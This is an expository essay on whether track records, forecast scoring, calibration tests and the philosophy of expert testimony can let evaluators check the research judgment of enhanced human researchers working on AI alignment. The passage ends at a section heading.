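# Track records and delayed outcomes as partial checks on research judgment

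## Research judgment and why outsiders cannot check it directly

Research judgment is the ability to choose good problems, methods and plans before the results are in. A physicist uses it to decide which anomaly to chase, and the head of a laboratory uses it to decide which line of work to fund for the next three years. Part of it is strategy, which people can debate openly. Another part is research taste, a feel for promising problems and experiments that the researcher often cannot fully explain.

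Checking research judgment matters in the debate over AI alignment, the problem of making artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue the goals their builders intend. Some writers doubt that today's researchers can solve this problem for systems much smarter than people. A few of them propose using biological or technical means to raise human intelligence well above its present range, and having the enhanced people work on the problem. Other people could check the proofs and programs that an enhanced researcher produced. But the researcher would also have views about which problems matter and which plans will work, and an unenhanced evaluator, whether a person or a body, would have to decide how far to act on them. Reading the researcher's reasoning would not help an evaluator who could not follow it.

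The evaluator can still wait for the outcomes. Over the years a researcher builds up a track record, which consists of all their dated predictions and choices whose outcomes are now known, including the failures.

### A choice between two projects

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the inner workings of neural networks. One of its tools is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-describes a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that people will be able to interpret each feature. Suppose a team has one year to work on this tool. It could scale the tool up to larger models and study its basic properties, which might open up a field or produce nothing useful. Or it could test whether the tool already outperforms simpler methods at some practical task, which would answer a smaller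 question sooner.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind at one point gave scaling and basic science as its two main goals. Team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted directly to the model's internal activity, did better and took little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines achieved much the same results as sparse autoencoders in other uses, such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data. They left open the possibility that sparse autoencoders might prove useful elsewhere.

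Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described his team's turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards work that researchers can validate on today's models, using test tasks that connect to concrete safety goals. Nobody can tell from the team's results whether the original bet was bad judgment, because good bets can lose and there is no second copy of the team that spent the same period on something else. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post about the same change of course, objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would affect the world. Both positions are compatible with every experiment the team ran, so the disagreement about what to do with the next several years is one of research judgment.

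People learn slowly from choices like these. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2021) writes in *Research Taste Exercises* that finding out whether an idea is good often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste in a year. The delay also grows with the size of the decision. A badly designed experiment may come to light within hours or days, a badly chosen problem after months, and a bad strategy after years. So the decisions an evaluator would most like to check have the fewest outcomes to check them against. A researcher who gets three pieces of feedback a year has only thirty after a decade, and each also reflects luck and how well the researcher carried out the idea.

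Olah's remedy is to collect much more feedback of lower quality. Someone who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. They can ask a mentor to rate the ideas from 1 to 10, and they can watch what happens when other people try them. This is sensible advice for a student, but the mentor's rating loses most of its value for an enhanced researcher, since a low score could mean that the idea is poor or that the mentor cannot see why it is good. Ordinary researchers already face a mild form of this problem. Christian Szegedy, in a reply that Olah reprints, thought that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas others had called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who defied their mentors and failed seldom get asked for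 advice. Watching other people try the ideas remains more useful because it depends on outcomes rather than opinions.

### The enhancement proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend human enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They do not think alignment is unsolvable in principle, but they argue that humans are not intelligent enough for their belief that they have a solution to be a reliable sign that they have one. Alchemists, for example, kept fooling themselves into believing they had the secret of turning lead into gold, though that belief ought to feel different from knowing the nuclear physics that does it. People can usually learn from such errors and try again, but Yudkowsky and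 Soares think that an error with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to do so.

They contrast the alchemists with Einstein, who worked out general relativity by thinking hard about slight early evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks in orbit. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice themselves rationalising and correct for it, until "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed". In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt, who also advocates human intelligence amplification, explains that this ability matters because people who get only one attempt at a problem need theory and foresight and cannot rely on experiment instead.

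The plan also assumes that frontier AI development has been halted and that a large number of enhanced researchers have years or decades to work. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that such researchers could not win a race against AI companies, and they call the prospects very uncertain even under these conditions. A test of judgment that takes ten years might fit within this plan, though it would be worthless in a race.

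As a claim about probabilities, the proposal is fairly exact. Write *W* for the fact that a plan works and *B* for the researcher's belief that it works. How far *B* should move an evaluator depends on the likelihood ratio,

P(*B* | *W*) / P(*B* | not *W*),

which compares how probable the belief is if the plan works with how probable it is if the plan fails, and which multiplies the odds on *W*. Take some invented numbers. One alignment plan in a hundred works. A good researcher today believes in a working plan 90% of the time and in a failing plan 30% of the time. The ratio is 3, so the researcher's confidence lifts the plan's chances from 1% to about 3%, which is weak evidence. Now let an enhanced researcher recognise working plans no more often, but believe in a failing one only once in a thousand times. The ratio is 900, and the same confidence lifts the plan's chances to about 90%.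 All of the difference comes from how seldom the enhanced researcher falls for a bad plan.

This makes the proposal a claim about reliability, which a track record can in principle test. An evaluator who cannot follow any of the reasoning can still count the times a researcher expected success and see how often it followed, although it takes a long run of successes to show that failures are rare.

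"Whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed" is also true of a person who only expects success at easy things, so an evaluator counting successes also has to know how hard the questions were and how often the researcher declined to commit. The If Anyone Builds It page also contains a weaker claim, that enhanced people would still make plenty of mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident or underconfident in tricky new domains. That is a claim about calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and it would justify much less. A perfectly calibrated researcher might give the best available plan a 60% chance of success, and an evaluator who fully trusted that number could still have good reason not to go ahead.

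If there is only one attempt at aligning superintelligence, a researcher's track record has to come from other problems, and the evaluator must assume that reliable judgment on those problems carries over to alignment.

### What an evaluator can check on delivery

Much of what an enhanced researcher produced would require no trust. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about AI systems that do alignment research, but its distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks also applies to human researchers. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some are still easy to supervise, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus. On others, people make systematic errors of judgment. The paper includes among these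 the task of steering a body of research, which means assessing whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough.

An evaluator can test a program, and proof-checking software can verify a formal proof line by line for someone who understands none of it. Neither check evaluates the decision to write that program or prove that theorem. For example, a flawless proof that an AI system is safe under certain assumptions doesn't show that those assumptions describe the system. Omissions are even harder to check. Other people can examine a gap that a reviewer finds in an argument, but they have no direct way to confirm even a brilliant reviewer's report that nothing is missing.

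Whole fields can misjudge such things. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves to travel. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because experiments could correct the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no safe equivalent, because the release of a misaligned system may be what exposes an overoptimistic assessment.

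In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can judge some work by whether a number goes up, such as a measure of how well a language model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, which includes biology and physics, they face looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted or whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data. Humans have a fairly strong record of answering these questions, which Carlsmith credits to contact with experiment and to formal methods such as mathematics. In conceptual research people can rely on neither, and the process ends once they have thought about the question, argued and arrived at a view. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and certain political debates, where disagreement is wide and stubborn and the human record seems to him much weaker.

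Alignment research includes both normal science and conceptual research. Experiments on the behaviour and internals of present AI models look to Carlsmith like unusually fast normal science. Threat models, overall strategies and proposals that nobody can yet test look like conceptual research. An enhanced researcher's opinion about which plan will work on a future superintelligence is mostly conceptual too.

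The boundary of conceptual research can move, though, because Carlsmith defines it by the tools available for judging the work, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because predictions and mathematics could test it. Some early ideas about deceptive AI and about supervising systems smarter than their supervisors began as pure argument, but researchers can now run experiments on parts of them. In futurism, Carlsmith notes, the answer often exists but the evaluator doesn't have it at the time of judging. A claim about what AI systems will do in 2035 can't be checked today but may be easy to check once 2035 arrives. Waiting does little for philosophical claims, such as those about the nature of agency, which may never become checkable.

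Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone judging a string theory textbook can read it and try to understand its claims, or can ask about the professors' reputation and the peer review. The less an evaluator understands the output, the more they have to rely on evaluating the process. A track record is evidence about a process, in this case how a researcher thinks.

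### How a novice can judge an expert

Philosophers have worked on this problem since Plato, whose Socrates asks in the *Charmides* whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*, which asks whether a novice can be justified in trusting one of two disagreeing experts over the other when the novice has no usable opinion of their subject and cannot become an expert in time. John Hardwig had earlier described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind, because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. Goldman answered that a novice can have reasons to think an expert's reasons are good without having the expert's reasons themselves.

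Goldman examined five possible sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who rate experts (including credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and past track records. The arguments consist largely of what he calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess. A novice can notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise, but he concedes that polished debating can be mistaken for it. An enhanced debater would presumably win most arguments against unenhanced opponents, whether right or wrong.

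Agreement helps only when it is partly independent. Suppose expert *X* believes a hypothesis *H* and expert *Y* concurs. In Goldman's analysis *Y*'s opinion adds something only if

P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

A disciple who would echo *X* whether *X* is right or wrong adds no evidence, and neither do a hundred such disciples. The first enhanced researchers would be few, and if they learned their methods from one another, their consensus might be little better evidence than a single opinion. Credentials have a related problem, because they depend on examiners who know the subject, and only other enhanced researchers could test the full extent of an enhanced researcher's abilities.

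Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that a statement is esoteric only relative to a time, so novices may later be able to check a statement that only experts could judge when it was made. This answers the objection that track records are circular because marking someone's past answers seems to require already knowing the right ones. In his example, an ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, while an astronomer could derive the answer. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. If a person's statements of this kind keep coming true, novices can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Luck becomes a poor explanation when the possible answers are innumerable, as with the series of steps that would land a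 spacecraft on the moon. Goldman admits that novices often cannot get these records; a juror, for example, cannot look up how the rival witnesses did in the past.

Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, revises this account and identifies its limits. He points out that whether it will rain tomorrow is not an esoteric question today, just one that cannot be verified yet. His criterion is whether outsiders can read the result of some test, as they can in domains he calls obvious, where anyone can see, for example, whether a car starts. Outsiders cannot do this in subtle domains, but they may still have grounds for trusting the experts there if an obvious domain relies on those experts' work. Reactors and bombs work, and nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, so outsiders have grounds for trusting particle physicists. A domain with no readable test and no such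 link is a cognitive island. Only experts can identify experts there, and people with poor judgment will choose advisers who make it worse.

Outsiders have few ways to check judgment in alignment strategy. The field's central claim is that a certain design will stay safe at superhuman ability, and outsiders cannot safely wait to see whether that is true. They can only check the smaller predictions that follow from a researcher's view of the field.

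Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He accepts that Goldman's criteria point to good experts, but argues that applying them in live disputes takes expertise. In his example, new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but are poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. A proper test of that would have to start by randomly assigning a wide sample of drivers to mechanics. The objection applies directly to research judgment, because the evaluator wants to know whether a project was the right one to do, and its success mainly shows that the researcher could do it.

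Levy also worries that in persistent disputes the parties contest the successes themselves. For example, studies still conflict on how the 2008 recession affected mortality, even though deaths are among the easier things to count. Researchers can partly solve this problem for forecasts by fixing the question, date and criterion in advance, which leaves much less room to argue about what a prediction meant. But forecasts still can't show what would have come of the projects that nobody ran.

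An evaluator who is willing to wait can check a researcher's judgment in three ways. The first is to score forecasts that carry dates and probabilities once the outcomes are known. The second is later confirmation, which means checking whether the beliefs a researcher recorded about an open question proved right. The third is to assess the productivity of the researcher's agendas, which are lines of research followed for years on the bet that they will produce useful results.

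An evaluator needs to know whether a researcher's judgment is good, and also whether the researcher is honest, which means reporting what they actually believe and aiming at the ends they profess. Goldman treats interests and biases separately from track records, and a study he cites illustrates why. Among published reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors, and a difference in skill is an unlikely explanation for that gap. Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced humans to pose no major alignment problem of their own, but that claim needs separate evidence from the claim that their judgment would be reliable.

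## How a forecasting record is scored

### From an opinion to a question

When a researcher says a method "will not scale", colleagues may learn something, but nobody can mark the remark right or wrong because it has no date or probability, and people who disagree about the method will probably also disagree about what counts as scaling. To score the researcher, an evaluator first has to turn the remark into a question that can be scored, which loses some of its meaning.

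Here is an invented case. Engineers can train a linear probe to flag answers in which a language model is deceiving the user. A researcher thinks that these probes will not scale. They might break down on bigger models, on longer tasks, or on models that have learned to disguise their internal activity, so the evaluator asks which of these the researcher means. The researcher means bigger models. The two of them then have to agree on how big, which test cases to use, how many misses amount to failure and how long to wait. They might end up with this:

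*By 31 December 2029, will anyone publish an evaluation in which a linear probe catches at least 90% of the deceptive answers in test set T, while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the honest ones, on a model with at least five trillion parameters?*

The researcher gives this a 20% chance. They also need a rule for settling the question that names who will judge the published evaluations and covers the case where there are none. If having no evaluations counts as "no", the researcher gets credit whenever the field loses interest in probes. If it cancels the question, the forecast drops out of the record. If teams publish only their successes, the questions that do get settled will be skewed towards "yes".

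The 20% combines two beliefs: how likely anyone is to run and publish a serious test, and how likely the probe is to pass if they do. One researcher might put these at 50% and 40%, and another at 25% and 80% because they admire the method but expect the field to ignore it. Both should answer 20% and will get the same score, even though they disagree about the method, which is what the evaluator wanted to know about. The evaluator could ask for the two probabilities separately and score the second only if someone runs the test, but would then have fewer answers to score.

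The score also leaves out the researcher's reasons. They might predict that probes will fail because large models represent deception in a way no linear classifier can detect. If the probes fail because somebody labelled the test set badly, the forecast scores just as well. A probe that catches 89% of the deceptive answers, just short of the threshold, settles the question as "no", though most people would say the method had scaled. Nor does the forecast include advice on what to fund. A method with a 20% chance of working may still be the best choice if it is cheap and the alternatives are worse.

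Asking several questions about the same opinion recovers some of this. The evaluator can set thresholds at 50%, 70% and 90%, ask about two model sizes, and add a question about how the probes fail. The answers will tend to be correlated, so ten such questions provide less evidence than ten independent ones. No set of questions can test the part of the opinion about systems that won't exist by the deadline.

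### Scores that reward honesty

Once a question is settled, the evaluator needs a rule for scoring the forecast. An obvious rule, which rewards exaggeration, penalizes the forecaster by the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 if they say 70%, but only 0.30 if they say 100%.

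Meteorologists knew the general problem well. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to work out the weather. His remedy was to square the gap. In the version now usual for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score of a single forecast is

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is the outcome. A record's score is the average over all its forecasts, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer every time scores 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier's own formula also counted the squared gap for the event's not happening, so his scores are twice as large.

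Squaring makes honesty the best policy, as a little algebra shows. If a forecaster really believes that the probability is *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the probability the forecaster states. The first term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so a forecaster who believes 70% but states 90% raises their expected score from 0.21 to 0.25.

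The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −log *p* if the event occurred and −log(1 − *p*) if it did not. Its expected value, −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), is also lowest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call rules with this property proper. Among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Proper rules encourage honest forecasts on the assumption that forecasters care only about their expected score, but a researcher who wants a project funded may care about other things.

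The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most over confident mistakes. If someone gives 99% to something that fails to happen, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6, using natural logarithms. At 99.9% it is 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite, so no later forecasts can make up for it. The Brier penalties at 99% and 99.9% are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.998. The case for enhancement depends on researchers who almost never expect a failing plan to succeed, so an evaluator checking for that should prefer the logarithmic rule, which better separates one error in a hundred from one in a thousand.

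The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose nineteen of twenty questions resolve "yes", and one forecaster says 99% every time while another says 88%. Lower scores are better under both rules below. The first forecaster does better on the Brier score (0.049 against 0.052), but the second does better on the logarithmic score (0.227 against 0.240). Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and they conclude that whoever picks the rule should have the eventual use in mind.

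### Calibration and discrimination

A single average does not show what a forecaster is good at. To find out, the evaluator can sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Let group *k* contain *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts, all stating probability *f*ₖ, and let *o*ₖ be the share of them that came true. Let *o* be the share that came true overall. The Brier score then equals

Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

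The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The second sum measures discrimination, which is how well the forecaster separated questions whose answer tends to be yes from those whose answer tends to be no. Greater discrimination lowers the score. The last term is the base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the questions and is greatest when the answer to half of them is yes.

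A researcher makes twenty forecasts, ten at 80%, of which eight come true, and ten at 30%, of which three come true. The calibration error is zero. Eleven of the twenty events happened, so the overall rate is 55% and the base-rate uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each group's rate is 0.25 from the overall rate, so discrimination is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the score is 0.2475 − 0.0625 = 0.185. A second person answers 55% to all twenty questions and is just as well calibrated, but scores 0.2475. A third sorts the questions into the same two groups as the first but is overconfident, saying 95% instead of 80% and 5% instead of 30%. This adds a calibration error of 0.0425, for a score of 0.2275.

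| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.185 |
| Always 55% | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.0425 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.2275 |

The overconfident forecaster gets a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated one who knows only the average. Foster and Hart (2023) give an extreme case in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25, where lower is better.

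Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but cannot add discrimination. In a series of 85 forecasts in Brier's paper, it rained on only about half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, but on 7% of those when the forecaster had put it below 20%. The probabilities were badly wrong, but the forecaster clearly knew something about the weather, and a reader with the table could have used it to improve the forecasts.

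An evaluator can make that translation as the record grows, without understanding the subject. Whenever the researcher says 95%, the evaluator substitutes the share of the researcher's earlier 95% forecasts that came true. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) builds on their earlier proof that this procedure, which they call "calibeating", does about as well in the long run as the original forecaster would with perfect calibration, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. In their view, a forecaster's expertise lies in how the forecasts sort the cases. So an enhanced researcher who was overconfident in a consistent way could still be very useful. But the evaluator needs many settled forecasts at each level of confidence before the translation is worth much, and the most important forecasts may be at levels the researcher rarely uses.

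Because of the base-rate term, a Brier score means little by itself. A score of 0.185 would be poor on questions that nearly always come out "no" and excellent on questions where no other forecaster can tell which will come out "yes". In their survey *Calibration* (2011), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra similarly say that a tester could use the logarithmic score to pass or fail a lone forecaster only by knowing beforehand how unpredictable the events were. Proper scores are useful, however, for comparing forecasters who have answered the same questions.

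### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A well-calibrated forecaster who always says 55% has at least learned the base rate. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can be sure of becoming well calibrated in the long run.

Their forecaster plays against an opponent called Nature, who decides each day whether it rains and tries to make the forecaster look badly calibrated. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses, because Nature can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep the day dry otherwise. If the forecaster picks each forecast partly at random, Nature cannot work it out in advance, and the forecaster wins.

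Foster and Vohra's survey gives a short proof, based on an argument that Sergiu Hart made in 1995. The number of days is fixed, and the forecaster can choose only from a grid such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The forecaster's loss is the calibration error at the end. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, including how it would randomize, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day from that strategy and the weather so far, and state the nearest number on the grid. Over many days, the frequencies of rain would closely match the forecasts. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy that Nature could announce.

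John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, announcing a randomised strategy first carries no disadvantage. So if the forecaster can keep the loss small against any strategy the opponent announces, then a single randomised strategy keeps it small against all of the opponent's strategies, even unannounced. That strategy uses past forecasts and outcomes but no meteorology.

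*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022) shows that *N*³ periods are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/*N*, or a thousand forecasts for an error of at most 0.1. A researcher with a few dozen settled forecasts could not rely on this guarantee and would have little reason to try, since stating the base rate is much simpler. The theorem matters because it shows that good calibration alone cannot prove knowledge, however long the record.

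Bad calibration is much more informative than good calibration. The survey quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts by political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists assigned a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists assigned 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time. An evaluator would have been right to distrust the probabilities these pundits gave.

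A natural response to the theorem is to check calibration on particular sets of days as well as overall. If rain follows the repeating pattern dry, dry, wet, wet, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, because it rains on all of them. A tester can add any number of such checks, but Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can still pass every check on a list, even an infinite list containing all the checks that a computer could carry out.

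Sandroni then proved a theorem that applies beyond calibration, to any test that gives its verdict after a finite number of periods and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass with high probability. An ignorant forecaster can pass any such test with the same high probability. The reason is again that a forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could state the true probabilities, which would pass with high probability. Keeping the test secret does not help, because a random choice among good tests is itself a good test. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that may take forever to pass a forecaster, provided that they reject in finite time and use only the forecasts actually made.

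All these theorems assume a forecaster with unlimited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a quick test that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass only by factoring numbers drawn in a certain way, and nobody knows an efficient method for doing that. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be suspicious when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. This is a problem for an evaluator judging an enhanced researcher, whose thinking would be far more complicated than any test the evaluator could devise.

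Another solution is to use the tester's prior beliefs. Stewart shows that a test can be effective if it is allowed to fail a true expert in cases that those beliefs make very unlikely. Real evaluators have prior beliefs, so this is a smaller concession than it sounds.

### Comparing forecasters

The most practical way around the impossibility proofs is to test two forecasters on the same questions. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one. The proofs relied on Nature having no meaningful way to surprise a lone forecaster, which is no longer the case when another forecaster knows the true probabilities.

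Their test starts with even odds on the two forecasters and, after each outcome, multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome. If the first researcher in the table says 80%, the second says 55% and the event happens, the odds move towards the first by a factor of 0.80/0.55, or about 1.45. If the event doesn't happen, the factor is 0.20/0.45, or about 0.44, which favours the second. Over all twenty questions, the factors multiply to a likelihood ratio of about 14 in favour of the researcher who can tell the questions apart. This test is equivalent to the logarithmic score, because the differences between two people's logarithmic scores add up to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

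Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, test whether each expert is still calibrated when the other experts' forecasts are taken into account. The person who always says 55% fails, because the event happens 80% of the time when the other researcher says 80% and 30% of the time when the other researcher says 30%. The other researcher passes, because the rival's constant 55% adds no information. Feinberg and Stewart prove that an expert who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass whatever the others do, and that false experts fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

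These guarantees depend on at least one forecaster knowing the truth, and no researcher, enhanced or otherwise, knows the true probability that a method will scale. Foster and Vohra's survey reports a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. Feinberg and Stewart describe a variant of their own test that resists joint manipulation of this kind. In practice, a comparison gives an evaluator a ranking of the participants, and how informative that ranking is depends on how good the participants are. An enhanced researcher who beats a fixed base rate has shown much less than one who beats a panel of good specialists forecasting the same experiments.

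### Why the forecasts have to come first

Nobody would give a forecaster credit for "predicting" last week's weather. It is harder to explain why it should matter whether a scientific theory came before or after the evidence for it. The theory and the evidence are the same either way, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both denied that a theory gains extra support from having predicted the evidence.

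Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, argued that predicting results in advance provides more support than accounting for them afterward, because a successful prediction is evidence about the predictor. In his example, one person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, reads back the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred results beforehand, and the first 99 tosses come out exactly as written. Both people now assert the same results and have the same 99 observations, but most people put the probability of heads on the last toss at about a half in the first case and near one in the second.

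The arithmetic supports them. Let *R* be the hypothesis that the person has a reliable method, and assume for simplicity that the alternative is pure guessing. Someone with a reliable method would get *n* tosses right for certain, and a guesser would do so with probability (1/2)ⁿ. After *n* correct predictions,

odds on *R* afterwards = odds on *R* before × 2ⁿ.

If a guesser has a 50% chance of getting each call right, an observer who initially puts the chance that a forecaster has a reliable method at one in a million will put it at about even after 20 correct calls and have practically no doubt after 99. Reading back known results leaves the odds unchanged, because a guesser could do that equally well.

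Maher thought that chemists had reasoned this way about Dmitri Mendeleev. In 1871 Mendeleev arranged the known elements in a table and described three unknown ones that would fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical of looking for numerical patterns among the elements. After gallium and scandium were found to match two of his descriptions, chemists became much more confident in the third, and the Royal Society gave him a medal before anyone had found it. His table had held 62 elements, so two more would hardly have changed anyone's mind as extra data alone. Maher concluded that chemists had changed their view of Mendeleev's method. Historians and philosophers still dispute how much the predictions mattered, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*.

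The argument requires that the observer is not already certain whether the method is reliable, and that making a prediction does not itself count against the predictor. Maher gives the example of an experimenter who knows the hundredth result and asks for predictions only when it was tails. Any prediction would then be a sign that the hundredth toss was tails, so a final call of heads would be suspect even after 99 correct predictions.

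Other philosophers have replied that the order of events matters only as a proxy for something else. Marc Lange changes the coin example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. It then hardly matters whether the person predicted the tosses or watched them, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that Maher has shown the order to matter in any scientifically significant way. For Worrall, the important question is whether the theorist needed the data to fix some adjustable part of the theory.

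Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify the danger as overfitting, which means making a theory match the accidents in a set of data as well as the underlying pattern. They compare two imaginary scientists. Penny builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If an observer can examine both theories, the difference in their histories need not matter. The observer can use, for example, a criterion due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike,

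log P(data | the best-fitting version of the theory) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. It rewards fit and charges for flexibility, and if Annie's theory scores as well as Penny's, then it deserves as much confidence. Penny's success carries extra weight only when the observer doesn't know what the theories were or how the scientists built them.

This is a good reply for scientists who can read each other's work, but it gives little help to an evaluator who cannot follow an enhanced researcher's reasoning. Suppose the researcher offers a theory of why some alignment methods worked over the past five years and others did not. The evaluator cannot count the theory's adjustable parts, tell how many versions the researcher discarded, or see the pattern as Lange's observer can. The evaluator may therefore be unable to tell a brilliant explanation from a clever rationalisation.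 A few correct forecasts would help to distinguish them, which makes prediction more valuable here than in ordinary science.

Roger White goes further and holds that prediction can carry extra weight even for an observer who understands the theory and all the evidence. He compares a theorist to an archer. When a theory fits a result it was not designed to fit, the fit is evidence of good aim, meaning that something reliable guided the theorist's choice. The fit is not evidence of this if the theorist designed the theory to produce it. White argues that even well-informed scientists do not fully know how reliable their own methods of judgment are, so they too can learn from a successful prediction.

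Eric Barnes adds that the important thing is someone's basis for endorsing a theory, however they first thought of it. A forecasting record should therefore include what the researcher knew when making each forecast, as well as its date, because a researcher who had already seen a colleague's preliminary results was partly reporting them.

Finnur Dellsén points out that there is more reason to suspect someone of manipulating or fabricating data to suit a theory when the theory predicted the data than when it was built to fit data already known. A researcher who publicly gives an experiment a 90% chance of success and then runs it has a motive to keep adjusting it until it succeeds. The evaluator can reduce this risk by having another team run the experiment, preferably one that has not seen the forecast.

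## How many outcomes separate skill from luck

In the last example, twenty settled questions favoured the better of two researchers by a likelihood ratio of about 14. Twenty outcomes would take nearly seven years to arrive at three a year, the rate assumed earlier for choices of research problem. The example also left out luck, since events happened exactly as often as the better researcher predicted.

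### The evidence in one settled question

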